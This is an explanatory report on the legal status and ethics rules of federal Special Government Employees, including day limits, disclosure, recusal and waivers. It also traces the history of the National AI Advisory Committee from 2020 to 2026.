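# Special Government Employees and Federal AI Advisory Committees

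## What a Special Government Employee is: the laws of 1962 and 1972

A Special Government Employee (SGE) is a person the United States government takes on for temporary duties, paid or unpaid, for no more than 130 days in any 365. The status lets a scientist, lawyer or company executive work for the government part-time while keeping a private job, under somewhat lighter ethics rules than those for regular federal employees. Most SGEs sit on boards and advisory committees, including the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which Congress created in 2020. A much smaller number advise agencies or the White House individually, as the venture capitalist David Sacks did on AI and cryptocurrency. A 1962 revision of the criminal conflict-of-interest laws created the status and governs the people who hold it, while the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 governs the committees.

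### The problem in 1962

Most of the conflict-of-interest laws in force before 1962 dated from the nineteenth century, when the government seldom used outside consultants. Congress had written them for full-time officials, but they were just as restrictive for someone who worked a few days a month. The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Workforce* (2016) recounts two cases from the hearings. A lawyer turned down a seat on an advisory committee about the civil service because he thought he would have to resign from his firm, which represented people before the Internal Revenue Service and other agencies. A former State Department official declined to return as a part-time consultant because the work would have exposed him to criminal liability. Congress had occasionally exempted temporary employees, but the exemptions were inconsistent.

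In 1960 a committee of the New York City bar association recommended that the law distinguish full-time from intermittent employees, and in October 1962 Congress did so. It made part-time advisers federal employees, subject to the bribery statute and to the conflict-of-interest ban on taking part in matters that affect their own finances. The rules it loosened for them were mainly the limits on outside work and outside pay.

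### The definition

The definition is in the U.S. Code's *§ 202. Definitions*, part of Title 18, the federal criminal code. It applies "for the purpose of" five other sections of that title, on representing outsiders before the government (203 and 205), lobbying after leaving office (207), financial conflicts (208) and private pay for government work (209). SGE status is therefore a category within conflict-of-interest law, and an agency needs some other statute to authorize hiring.

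An SGE must be an officer or employee of the executive or legislative branch, an independent agency or the District of Columbia. The definition covers people serving "with or without compensation", so an unpaid adviser counts as a federal employee for these purposes just as a paid one does. The duties must be temporary but can be full-time or intermittent, so a consultant can qualify by working every weekday for five months or only on Tuesdays. The 130-day ceiling applies to "any period of three hundred and sixty-five consecutive days" rather than to a calendar year, which on its face stops an adviser from working the last 130 days of one year and the first 130 of the next.

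Section 202 also covers some people who have little to do with expert advice. Part-time magistrate judges are SGEs, as are independent counsels (however long they serve), the part-time local representatives of members of Congress, and reserve and National Guard officers on active duty solely for training. Enlisted members of the armed forces are not SGEs.

The section does not forbid anyone from working more than 130 days. If an agency expects a person to serve longer than that, the person is a regular employee, subject to the full set of rules.

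### Counting the days

An SGE who serves the full 130 days in a year works an average of two and a half days a week, which is close to a half-time job. A member of a committee that holds four two-day meetings a year is also an SGE, but serves only eight days, about 6 percent of the limit.

When an agency appoints someone, it must estimate in good faith how many days that person will serve over the following year, and it may designate the person an SGE only if the estimate is 130 days or fewer. This reading of the law goes back to a presidential memorandum of May 1963. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, followed it in 1979. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which writes and interprets the executive branch's ethics rules, wants agencies to decide in advance so that new advisers know which rules bind them.

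In practice, the 130-day limit applies to the estimate made at appointment, so an adviser who works more days than estimated remains an SGE for the rest of that year. The agency must take the overrun into account when it makes a new estimate for the next year, and it would struggle to defend a forecast of 130 days for someone who has just worked 170. However, in *United States v. Baird* (1994), a case about a reserve officer, the federal appeals court in Washington remarked that an employee who serves more than 130 days can no longer count as an SGE. GAO explains that the remark was not necessary to the court's decision, so the executive branch has no duty to follow it. If a later ruling adopted it, an adviser who exceeded 130 days would become subject to the stricter criminal rules partway through the year.

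Any part of a day worked counts as a full day. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Days of Service by Special Government Employees* (2007) reaffirmed this for a lower threshold of 60 days, after which an SGE faces tighter limits on representing outsiders before the government. If days are counted the same way toward the 130-day limit, an adviser who takes one two-hour call on each of 130 days uses up the allowance in 260 hours, the equivalent of 32.5 eight-hour days. Doing the same work in full days would leave about 97 days. The State Department caps some of its rehired retirees at 1,040 hours a year, which equals 130 days only if they always work eight-hour days. OGE's *Special Government Employees Not Serving on Federal Boards* (2017) lists guidance under which certain activities alone do not require an agency to count a day.

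In October 2024 OGE issued a legal advisory on two harder cases, travel days and past service as a regular employee. Counting travel days would make little difference for a committee member who flies in for eight one-day meetings, since a travel day on either side of each would bring the total only to 24. It would matter much more for someone who works in Washington two days a week, because two separate travel days each week would raise the total from 104 days a year to 208.

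Past service counts toward the 60-day test, which covers the previous year, but not toward the 130-day estimate, which covers the coming year. Justice Department officials told GAO about a senior political appointee who resigned to return to academia and the next day became an intermittent consultant to the same department. The department treated the person as an SGE, regardless of the length of the earlier service, because the consultancy would last no more than five months and involve no more than 130 days of work.

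Agencies mostly rely on supervisors to count the days SGEs work. Of the five agencies GAO examined, the Justice Department let SGEs track their own days, and the National Science Foundation had built an alert into its personnel system. State Department officials knew of advisers who had worked more than 130 days, and the department then reconsidered their status for the following year.

### What the 1972 Act added

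The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 governs how groups of outsiders advise the government, which the 1962 law does not cover. Congress passed it because it worried that advisory committees had multiplied without much control and that some gave industries private access to officials. FACA applies when the President or an agency sets up or uses a group to obtain advice, unless every member is a full-time or permanent part-time federal employee.

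Such a committee needs a charter before it can meet. The charter states the committee's purpose, the official it reports to, its expected costs and how often it will meet. Most charters lapse after two years unless the agency renews them. A designated federal officer, who must be a government employee, calls or approves each meeting, approves the agenda, attends, and may adjourn the meeting. The agency announces meetings in advance and opens them to the public, with exceptions for matters such as classified information. It must also make minutes and working papers available. The membership must be suited to the committee's task and fairly balanced in its points of view. The officials who receive the committee's advice make the decisions.

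The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act* reports that 1,009 federal advisory committees with 72,200 members held 7,421 meetings in fiscal year 2015, at a cost of more than $367 million. Each committee met about seven times on average, so a member who serves eight days a year is much closer to the norm than one who serves 130.

FACA does not apply to a consultant who individually advises an official. The consultant is subject to the employee ethics laws, but not to the requirements that a committee have a charter, hold public meetings and include members with differing views.

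### Committee members, consultants and contractors

A committee can include three legal kinds of member. An SGE gives his or her own best judgment. A representative speaks for an outside interest, such as a trade association or a union, and is not a government employee, so the employee conflict-of-interest laws do not apply. A regular government employee may also serve, under the full ethics rules. A computer scientist whom an agency picks for her knowledge of machine learning should be an SGE, while a delegate sent to state the software industry's position is a representative.

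When an agency classifies an expert as a representative, the expert does not have to file a financial disclosure and the agency does not have to review one. GAO found that some agencies might still be misclassifying experts this way even after OGE and the General Services Administration, which oversees advisory committees, had clarified the rule. OGE officials said in 2016 that most of their recommendations about SGEs after full reviews of agency ethics programs concerned the choice between the two classifications, though they believed agencies had improved. Even when an agency correctly classifies members as SGEs, their disclosures may not be reviewed. When GAO examined advisory committees at the Environmental Protection Agency, it found that no ethics official had signed off on 17 of 74 disclosure forms from SGEs.

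Outside the committees, agencies most often hire individual SGEs under 5 U.S.C. 3109, which lets them appoint experts and consultants for temporary or intermittent work without the usual competition, provided an appropriation or another statute authorizes it. An expert must be someone whom others in the field regard as an authority or an unusually skilled practitioner. GAO found such people evaluating research programs at the National Science Foundation, helping the Justice Department prepare congressional testimony, and working as physical scientists at the State Department. An appointment under section 3109 does not by itself make someone an SGE, and an expert whom the agency expects to work 200 days in the year is not one.

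An independent contractor may do very similar work but is not a federal employee, so the ethics laws for employees do not apply.

### How many there are

Senator Chuck Grassley asked for the 2016 count. According to Government Executive (2016), his interest began in 2013, when he learned that Huma Abedin, an aide to Hillary Clinton, had been an SGE at the State Department while also working for the Clinton Foundation and a private advisory firm. GAO reported 40,424 SGEs at the end of 2014, about 1 percent of the government's civilian and military personnel. Only 1,138 (3 percent) were experts and consultants who did not serve on boards or committees.

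Agencies reported 2,428 people in that small group in 2005, a peak of 3,134 in 2009, then 1,288 in 2012, 515 in 2013 and 1,138 in 2014. The low point is mostly a reporting error. The Department of Health and Human Services reported 646 such employees in 2012 and 4 in 2013, which accounts for 642 of that year's drop of 773. The department later told GAO that the correct figure for 2013 was 609 but could not explain the difference. That figure is also doubtful, because the department's personnel office counted 500 to 600 such employees every year at the Food and Drug Administration alone, while FDA officials knew of one and said most of the agency's SGEs sat on committees.

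State Department personnel and ethics officials disagreed about which of their earlier hires were SGEs. The government's central personnel database could not produce a complete list of SGEs because agencies did not have to use the code that identifies them. OGE officials said they questioned any change of 20 percent or more in an agency's figures, yet the fall from 646 to 4 remained in the published data.

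GAO asked OGE to find out whether other agencies had the same difficulties. OGE surveyed 135 agencies and found that 48 had employed experts or consultants as SGEs in 2015. Seventeen of the 48 reported problems with their data, such as tracking by hand and poor coordination with personnel offices. OGE concluded that the problems were not systemic, which was generous given that more than a third of the 48 had reported them. GAO has since closed both of its recommendations as implemented. It closed the one to Health and Human Services in June 2023, after the department built a query that separates board members from other SGEs.

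The total has fallen since 2014. Agencies reported 37,748 SGEs in OGE's *Results from the Annual Agency Ethics Program Questionnaire* for 2024 and 33,470 in the edition for 2025, a drop of 11 percent. Three agencies had 95 percent of the 2025 total. These totals include everyone who served at any time in the year, whereas the 2014 figure counts only those serving on December 31, so the decline since 2014 is probably steeper than the difference between the figures. OGE does not independently verify what agencies submit.

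Records of SGE appointments can still be incomplete, as they are for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative. Defense One (2026) reports that GAO identified 206 people who worked for DOGE in the Executive Office of the President, or on detail from it, between January 2025 and January 2026. At least 27 were SGEs. GAO could not establish the type of appointment for more than 150 of the 206, because many agencies did not provide the information. OGE officials told GAO that they had not reviewed an ethics program in the Executive Office since 2023.

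## Disclosure, recusal and waivers for part-time advisers

The main conflict-of-interest rule for federal employees, section 208 of Title 18, applies to SGEs as it does to regular employees. Even an adviser who works two days a year must stay out of a government matter that would affect his or her finances, unless an exemption or a waiver applies. Other rules are more lenient for SGEs, mostly those on who sees their financial disclosures, how they obtain a waiver, whether an outside employer may pay them, and whom they may represent before the government.

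### Financial disclosure

Public disclosure dates from the Ethics in Government Act of 1978, passed after the Watergate scandal. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure by Federal Officials and Publication of Disclosure Reports* explains that whether someone must file publicly usually depends on pay and time. An SGE files a public report if he or she works more than 60 days in a calendar year and either holds a position above GS-15, the top grade of the main civil service pay scale, or receives basic pay of at least 120 percent of the lowest GS-15 rate. Almost all other SGEs file a confidential report, OGE Form 450. An unpaid adviser therefore usually files the confidential form, regardless of wealth.

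The public report lists private income of $200 or more and its source, assets worth over $1,000, debts above $10,000, gifts, outside positions and agreements about future jobs. It generally gives values in broad bands and covers much of the same information for a spouse and dependent children. The STOCK Act of 2012 also requires public filers to report share trades of more than $1,000 within 30 days of learning of them, and no later than 45 days after the trade. The agency's ethics office keeps the reports, and anyone may ask to see one, but only those of the highest officials are posted online.

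Form 450 requires similar information but not the value of each holding. The agency's ethics officials compare it with the work the adviser will do and keep it confidential. *Executive Branch Financial Disclosure, Qualified Trusts, and Certificates of Divestiture*, the disclosure rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, describes both kinds of report as a means of finding conflicts, not as statements of net worth. Several of the exemptions below depend on dollar limits, so an official who sees an AI company's shares on a Form 450 has to ask the adviser how much they are worth.

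An SGE who would otherwise have to file a public financial disclosure report can ask OGE, through the agency, for an exemption. The Code of Federal Regulations allows this only if the government specially needs the person's services, a conflict of interest is unlikely, and public disclosure is unnecessary in the circumstances.

### When an adviser must stay out of a matter

Section 208 applies when an employee takes part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter, knowing that the matter will have a "direct and predictable effect" on his or her financial interests. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) explains each element with examples.

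Giving advice or making a recommendation can count as taking part, so a committee member cannot argue that the committee only advises and an official decides. Marginal involvement does not count. In one example, a personnel specialist who owns $20,000 of shares in a company her agency is investigating may still tell the investigators how many people they are allowed to hire.

A financial interest is any potential for gain or loss, regardless of the amount. There must be a real possibility that the government's action will affect that interest, and the effect must follow closely from the action itself rather than from its influence on the economy as a whole. Suppose a university researcher joins a committee reviewing a heart device made by Alpha Medical, which also pays the university to help develop a kidney dialysis device. The researcher may take part because nothing suggests that the heart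 review will affect the dialysis contract. If the committee were reviewing the dialysis device, the researcher would have to stay out, because the contract obliges the university to carry out any further testing needed to answer the committee's concerns.

The law also treats certain other financial interests as the adviser's own: those of a spouse, minor child or general partner; those of any organization the adviser serves as an officer, director, trustee, partner or employee; and those of any organization with which the adviser is negotiating or has arranged a future job. An adviser employed by an AI company therefore has a conflict in any matter that affects the company's finances, even if the adviser owns no shares in it. A spouse's employer is not on the list, so a spouse's fixed salary from an affected company creates no conflict under section 208 unless the matter could affect the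 spouse's own job, pay or investments. A separate rule on impartiality may still require the adviser to step aside when a spouse's employer, a client or a close business contact is a party to the matter.

Whether section 208 applies at all depends on the kind of matter:

- **Broad policy** is aimed at a large and diverse group, and section 208 does not cover it. A change to workplace safety rules for every employer in the country is an example.
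- **A particular matter of general applicability** focuses on a distinct class of people or companies without naming any of them, as a regulation for meatpacking plants does.
- **A particular matter involving specific parties** concerns identified people or organizations, usually through a contract, grant application, investigation or lawsuit.

A single initiative can contain more than one kind of matter. A proposal for broad health care reform is not a particular matter, but a regulation to carry out its section on drug prices is, because it focuses on pharmaceutical companies. An AI strategy could likewise include a particular matter if one chapter dealt with a few developers.

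### Exemptions for shares and outside jobs

Until 1989, each agency could write its own exemptions from section 208. Congress then gave that power to the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) alone, according to OGE's *Text of Regulation*, and OGE's government-wide exemptions took effect in January 1997. In 2002, OGE raised the basic limit for shares from $5,000 to $15,000, as its *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) records.

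For matters with specific parties, the $15,000 limit applies to the adviser's combined holdings in all the affected companies. It rises to $25,000 if some of those companies are affected but are not parties, such as a competitor of a firm seeking approval for a drug. For matters of general applicability, an adviser may own up to $25,000 of shares in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them together. These figures come from the January 2021 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Justice Department's *Summary of Government Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees* (2006, updated November 2023) gives the same limits but omits the one for non-parties.

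Shares owned by a spouse or minor children count toward the limits. If a rising share price takes the total over a limit, the adviser must stop work on the matter, obtain a waiver or sell the excess. The exemptions cover only publicly traded securities. Shares count as publicly traded if the company has registered them with the Securities and Exchange Commission and listed them on an exchange. Diversified mutual funds have no dollar limit, but the limit for funds that concentrate on one industry is $50,000 across all the adviser's funds in that sector. A large holding in a technology fund could therefore be a problem for someone advising on AI.

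Under another exemption, an SGE on a FACA committee may work on a matter of general applicability even though it affects his or her outside employer. Almost any industry expert on an advisory committee would have this conflict. For example, a chemist at a drug company may help a committee develop standards for AIDS vaccine trials while the company is developing such a vaccine.

The Department of Health and Human Services' *Ethics Training for Special Government Employees* sets out the limits of this exemption. The matter may affect the member or the employer only as part of a class, not in a special or distinct way. The exemption does not cover shares in the employer. The member must also be an actual employee, which excludes some paid consultants.

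The requirement about distinct effects could matter a lot in AI, where only a few companies build the most advanced models. A similar exemption for university staff on leave uses the same wording. In one of its examples, every university could apply for grants for jet propulsion research, but only two or three had the equipment to do the work, so an employee on leave from one of them could not help design the program. By the same reasoning, a committee member might have to stay out of work on a rule for "all frontier developers" if in practice it would apply to only two or three companies, including the member's own.

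### The two kinds of waiver

When no exemption applies, the government can waive the conflict in writing. Section 208(b)(1) allows a waiver for any employee if the official granting it decides that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of the employee's work. The official may consider the size of the interest, its share of the employee's total assets, the employee's role and the sensitivity of the matter, but not statements about the employee's good character. Because total assets count, a stake too large for a professor might be acceptable for a billionaire.

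A waiver under section 208(b)(3) is available only to SGEs who serve on, or are being considered for, a FACA committee. The appointing official reviews the person's financial disclosure report and certifies that the need for their services outweighs the potential for a conflict. Factors include how unusual the person's qualifications are and how hard it would be to find someone equally qualified without the conflict. This is the easier test for a sought-after expert to meet, because even a large financial interest can be waived if the need is greater.

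The official responsible for the appointment, or someone to whom that official's authority has passed, signs both kinds of waiver, so the person who wanted the adviser often decides whether the conflict matters. The official should consult OGE beforehand where practicable and must send it a copy of the waiver afterwards, but does not need its approval.

Agencies must release either kind of waiver to anyone who asks, but may remove information that the Freedom of Information Act protects. For a (b)(3) waiver, they must also withhold financial details beyond what the person had to disclose. Since Form 450 does not ask what holdings are worth, the public can apparently learn which company's shares a committee member owns but not their value.

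Neither waiver can be retroactive. An adviser breaks the law by taking part while disqualified, and a waiver only removes the disqualification from the time the official signs it. The tests would also make little sense afterwards, because they are for deciding whether the government should accept a risk, which it would already have taken. But a waiver can cover interests that the adviser expects to acquire later, if it describes them specifically enough.

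### A worked example

Suppose a researcher at an AI company joins a federal advisory committee as an SGE. She owns $40,000 of the company's listed shares and has no other relevant investments. The committee has three items on its agenda.

She may take part in discussions of **a broad national AI strategy**. A strategy that covers schools, hospitals, the armed forces and the whole economy is directed at a large and diverse group, so section 208 does not apply. The same would be true if her shares were unlisted. If the discussion turned to subsidies for the few companies that train the largest models, that part would probably be a particular matter, and she should treat it like the next item.

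**A testing rule for frontier developers.** She may not take part without a waiver, because her $40,000 in shares exceeds the $25,000 limit for a single company. The rule is a particular matter of general applicability, so the exemption for committee members covers the conflict from her job, provided that the rule affects her employer only as one of a class. The exemption does not cover her shares. She could instead sell at least $15,000 worth, but if she sold only that much, any rise in the price would put her over the limit again.

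If the shares were unlisted, there would be no exemption for small holdings, so even $1,000 worth would disqualify her if the rule would directly and predictably affect their value. She would have to obtain a waiver or sell all of them, which is often difficult with a private company. Stock options could cause the same problem, because the regulation's definition of a security does not mention them.

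The adviser may not take part in a matter involving a contract with her employer. The exemption for her job does not apply because the contract involves specific parties, and her shares exceed the $15,000 limit. Selling every share would not be enough, because the law would still treat her employer's interest as hers. She would also be barred if the shares were unlisted. An official could in theory grant a waiver, but the contract would benefit her employer individually, which weighs against one.

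OGE can change the dollar limits by regulation, as it did in 2002. The answer on the testing rule would change only if the limit for one company were at least $40,000, and the answer on the contract would be the same at any limit.

### Outside pay, representing others and leaving

Section 209 forbids regular employees to accept pay from a private source for their government work. It does not apply to SGEs, so an AI company can keep paying an employee's full salary on the days he or she advises the government. Stock that technology companies award as part of pay sometimes raises hard questions for regular employees under section 209. OGE lists a March 2026 Justice Department opinion on how the section applies to stock units awarded to people before they joined the government. SGEs do not face these questions, though their stock can still create a conflict under section 208.

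Sections 203 and 205 restrict representing other people before the government, and taking a share of the fees when a colleague does so. A regular employee generally may not do this before any federal agency or court. For an SGE, the ban at first covers only matters with specific parties in which the SGE has taken part for the government. After more than 60 days of service in a year, it also covers any matter with specific parties pending in the department where the SGE works. A lawyer who advises the Commerce Department for eight days a year could therefore represent an AI company in an unrelated licensing case there, but not if she worked 61 days.

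The 60-day mark also affects several other rules. According to the Justice Department, an SGE who works no more than 60 days may accept payment for speeches and articles about the department's general work, unless they concern a specific-party matter in which the SGE took part. For an SGE who works more than 60 days, the restriction also covers current assignments.

Section 207 applies once an SGE's appointment ends, not after each meeting. It permanently bars former employees from representing others before the government on specific-party matters in which they took part personally and substantially. For two years, it also bars them from doing so on specific-party matters that were pending under their official responsibility during their last year of service. Highly paid former officials also may not lobby their old agency on any subject for one year, but this ban affects SGEs only if they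 served at least 60 days in their final year. None of these bans stops a former adviser from taking a job with any particular company.

SGEs remain subject to the usual rules on gifts and may not use nonpublic information for private gain. For example, a committee member who learns of a planned testing requirement may not warn their employer before the government announces it.

The bar on lobbyists comes from presidential policy rather than from these statutes, so a later president can change it without Congress. In June 2010 President Obama directed agencies not to appoint registered federal lobbyists to advisory committees. Several lobbyists sued, and in January 2014 a federal appeals court revived their case. That August the Office of Management and Budget narrowed the bar to people who serve in an individual capacity, which includes SGEs. A registered lobbyist could still represent a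 trade association on a committee but could not serve as an independent expert.

### Are the rules too light?

The main argument for lighter rules is that they help the government recruit advisers. If section 209 applied to SGEs, an AI researcher would have to give up their salary for the days they spent on a committee that meets four times a year. Without the employment exemption, almost nobody from an AI company could advise on rules for AI companies, and the government would depend on academics, retired people and its own staff. Another argument is that part-time advisers usually make recommendations rather than decisions.

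A conflict of interest does not shrink with the number of days worked. A researcher who helps draft a testing rule in one afternoon has as much to gain from it as an official who works on it all year. The need to recruit advisers is a good reason to let them keep their jobs, but a weaker reason to let them work on matters that affect their investments. The regulation largely follows this distinction by exempting advisers' jobs and limiting their shares. The distinction is less clear at AI companies that pay researchers partly in stock, and the exemption helps less there than it seems to.

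The advocacy group Public Citizen argues in *Ethics Rules, or Lack Thereof, that Apply to "Special Government Employees"* that the rules are too weak. It wrote the paper about Elon Musk, then the head of DOGE. It says SGEs may take part in matters that affect their finances as long as the effect is not unique to them or their employer. This overstates the exemption, which applies only to members of FACA committees, and only when the matter is one of general applicability and the financial interest comes from a job. Musk owned large stakes in companies and did not clearly sit on such a committee, so an adviser in his position could not have relied on the exemption for those stakes.

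The group is more persuasive about enforcement. It points out that President Trump, who had appointed Musk, would also have judged his conflicts, and it complains of a lack of guidance and enforcement from OGE, the Attorney General and agency ethics officials. Confidential filing makes outside checks harder, and the unsigned forms GAO found at the Environmental Protection Agency suggest internal checks can fail too.

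Arguments against more disclosure are that anyone can already request a copy of a waiver and that publicity might drive experts away. The National Academy of Public Administration concluded in 2013 that posting officials' financial reports online did little to detect conflicts and could harm employees. That study concerned people who already filed public reports, so it offers little evidence on whether wealthy unpaid advisers should be able to file confidentially. Congress could require public reports from advisers with very large holdings in the industries they advise on, and keep the confidential Form 450 for others, such as a professor who attends four meetings a year.

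## The National AI Advisory Committee from 2020 to 2026

Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) in section 5104 of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The committee advises the President and the National AI Initiative Office, a White House office that coordinates federal AI work. It met often from May 2022 until January 2025. No later meeting can be confirmed, although the committee still exists in law and invites nominations.

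### The law and the first members

The Act became law on January 1, 2021, when Congress overrode President Trump's veto of the defense bill that contained it. Section 5104, which appears in the U.S. Code under the title *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, requires the Secretary of Commerce to appoint the members after consulting the White House science office and five other department and intelligence officials. It lists 13 subjects for advice, including American competitiveness, the workforce, legal accountability and "progress toward artificial general intelligence". The chair must set up a subcommittee on law enforcement, which covers bias (including in facial recognition), data security, police adoption of AI, and legal standards.

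Congress exempted NAIAC from the usual two-year expiry and required it to submit a first report within a year and another at least every three years. The Commerce Department did not name the first members until April 2022, more than three months after the first report was due.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that supports the committee, published the names in NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. By employer, the 27 were:

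- **Companies (12):** Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Credo AI, DataRobot, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, Parity, Salesforce, SAS and Workday.
- **Universities (7):** Brooklyn Law School, Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Ohio State, Rice, Stanford and the University of California, San Diego.
- **Nonprofits, labor and trade groups (8):** among them the research institute Data & Society, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, and BSA, which represents software companies.

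Miriam Vogel of the nonprofit EqualAI chaired the committee, and James Manyika of Google was vice chair. The Act lists federal laboratories as a source of members, but none of the 27 members came from one.

### Terms of service

NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter*, filed in September 2024, sets the current rules. The committee has between 9 and 35 members, who usually serve three years and may serve two terms in a row. They receive travel expenses but no pay. Members whom the Secretary appoints for their own expertise are SGEs, so they file Form 450 every year and take ethics training. The charter also allows representative members and regular federal employees. It requires at least two meetings a year and estimates annual costs at about $750,000, plus the time of two full-time staff.

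The committee has a quorum when a simple majority of the members without a conflict of interest in the matter is present. If a question had posed a conflict for all 12 company employees among the first members, the committee could have acted on it with 8 of the other 15 present.

The law enforcement subcommittee must persuade the full committee before its advice can go to the President. The committee submits its required reports to the President and Congress through the Secretary of Commerce.

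### What the committee produced

The Year 1 report came out in May 2023. A draft that MeriTalk described had 13 objectives and 23 recommended actions, under the themes of AI leadership, research, the workforce and international cooperation. The final version had 14 objectives and 24 actions.

In its second year the committee reorganized its working groups and held public sessions nearly every month, according to NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Year Two Insights Report* (2024). It also began to publish shorter recommendations on single subjects. The archive list in NIST's *NAIAC* (2025) has 19 of these, dated from August 2023 to September 2024. They ranged from a broad call for better AI literacy to two February 2024 proposals to narrow the exceptions that let agencies leave AI systems out of their public inventories.

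In October 2023, the committee stated that concern about existential risk should not detract from AI's existing risks and opportunities. In May 2024, it published findings and recommendations on AI safety.

The committee's last known report was for the new Trump administration. NAIAC's (2025) agenda for a one-hour online meeting on January 28, 2025, set aside 50 minutes to discuss the report and vote on it. The committee approved ten priorities: the workforce, AI literacy, education, science, health, government, small business, governance, "AI for the American people" and law enforcement. The NAIAC draft repeatedly cites Trump's first-term orders, evidently to make its advice more welcome. It also wrongly credits him with signing the Act in December 2019; the Act became law over his veto more than a year later.

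### Did the government act on its advice?

In an undated fact sheet, NAIAC says that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI "operationalized many of NAIAC's recommendations". The fact sheet lists eight results, including chief AI officers at agencies, a White House AI council and a national research resource. But only one of NAIAC's 19 shorter recommendations came out before October 2023. Five came out in the same month as the order and 13 came out afterwards, so any large influence on the order must have come mainly from the Year 1 report or from private contacts.

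The committee supported the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and data that they could not otherwise afford. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot in 2024, but the idea was older than the committee. Congress had already started the project in the 2020 Act, which set up a separate task force to study the resource and draw up a plan for it.

The committee has a better case for having influenced the policy on chief AI officers. Its Year 1 report preceded Biden's order by five months, and the policy outlasted the order, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still lists a chief AI officer as a requirement for agencies. The timing is consistent with the committee's own claim that its advice led to the policy, but officials could have got the idea elsewhere.

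NIST launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. In January 2025 NAIAC asked the government to authorize the institute and increase its funding. Five months later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reorganized it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on national security and on serving industry. A House bill would now give the center a basis in law, but the House Science Committee had already passed a similar bill in 2024, before NAIAC made its request. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, the House Science Committee's background paper for a January 2026 hearing, recounts this history.

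Among Trump's policies, those on AI education most closely match the committee's recommendations. The committee proposed that the White House convene a national AI literacy campaign, and in April 2025 Trump created an AI education task force and a student competition. Again, others had made similar proposals. The House Science Committee had passed two AI education bills in 2024, and a House task force had recommended investment in school AI education that December. The administration also says that its AI Action Plan of July 2025 took in more than 10,000 public comments.

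In each case the government did something close to what the committee wanted, but there is another good explanation for why it did so. The committee probably helped build agreement on ideas already in circulation. That is a form of influence, but a member could not honestly claim that any of these policies would not exist without NAIAC.

### What became of the committee

The January 2025 report faced an uncertain reception from the start. FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* noted that links on the committee's website, including the one to members' biographies, now led to the White House home page. Vogel told the meeting that she hoped the report would begin a dialogue with the new administration.

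In March, Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (2025) said that the report would go to NIST and the Commerce Secretary, and then to the White House. It did not date the vote, which may have been the January vote or a later one, so January 28, 2025 is the last meeting with a firm date. If there were no later meetings, the committee fell short of its charter's minimum of two meetings that year.

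In November 2026, NIST's official page, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, listed no scheduled meetings. It named no members but gave an email address for requesting a list. The terms of the first 27 members would have expired around April 2025 unless the Secretary renewed them. Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, appointed four more members after the first 27, for three-year terms, and some of those terms may still be running. But members serve at the Secretary's discretion, so the dates alone don't show how many remain, if any.

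In September 2025, GAO counted NAIAC among ten groups that oversee or advise on federal AI, and listed appointing its members as a current duty of the Commerce Department. GAO drew on laws, charters and websites, so this confirms that the committee legally exists, but not that it was active. The charter runs until September 2028 unless ended or renewed sooner.

NIST has also kept recruiting. It updated the page in July 2026, and both the page and an undated NIST bulletin say that members may have to advise on subjects in Trump's AI Action Plan. NIST would have had little reason to add this if it had given up on the committee. But it issues a routine call for nominations to all its committees every year, and the notice takes almost no effort.

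Congress is considering changes to the Act, but its main bill would neither revive nor abolish the committee. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would add a new section for the AI center at NIST, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, and leave section 5104 unchanged. The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* records a 29–0 vote to approve the bill in June 2026. The center's director would have to seek the views of companies, academics and nonprofits, and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. That could give the government much of the outside advice that NAIAC was meant to provide, without a standing committee or its public meetings.

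In October 2026, the White House gave a new task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). NAIAC's statutory duties cover many of the same subjects.

### The wider cuts to advisory committees

Many other committees have fared worse. *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*, an August 2026 NPR report published by Michigan Public, cites a *Nature* analysis that found more than 100 science-focused committees terminated in Trump's second term. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counts 150 terminated at science agencies in 2025 alone. One committee, on long COVID, had 14 members and never met. The White House said the committees it dissolved "were found to be redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective", but did not explain individual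 decisions. NASA described the end of its astrophysics committee as a merger.

NAIAC probably still exists on paper because it was created by statute. An administration can close a committee that an agency created at its own discretion, whereas abolishing NAIAC would take an act of Congress. But the law cannot make officials call meetings or read reports, and a dormant committee gives its members little more influence over policy than a dissolved one would.

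The administration still wants outside experts in some places. The Energy Department's new science committee, formed in February 2026, has members from Nvidia and Google DeepMind. An earlier committee at the department advised its leaders against an investment in supercomputers, and they reluctantly agreed, according to Juan Meza, a mathematician who served on the committee and spoke to NPR. That committee answered a specific question for officials who had a decision to make, which NAIAC seldom did. Such questions also make conflicts of interest more likely. An Nvidia employee serving as an SGE might well have to stay out of a discussion about buying supercomputers.

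### Membership as a career step

To apply to NAIAC, candidates email NIST a CV and a letter in which they name their field and say whether they want to join the committee, the law enforcement subcommittee or both. They may nominate themselves, and letters of recommendation are optional. According to NIST's *Request for Nominations for Members* (2025), NIST accepts nominations at any time and considers them when places fall vacant. Registered federal lobbyists may not serve in an individual capacity.

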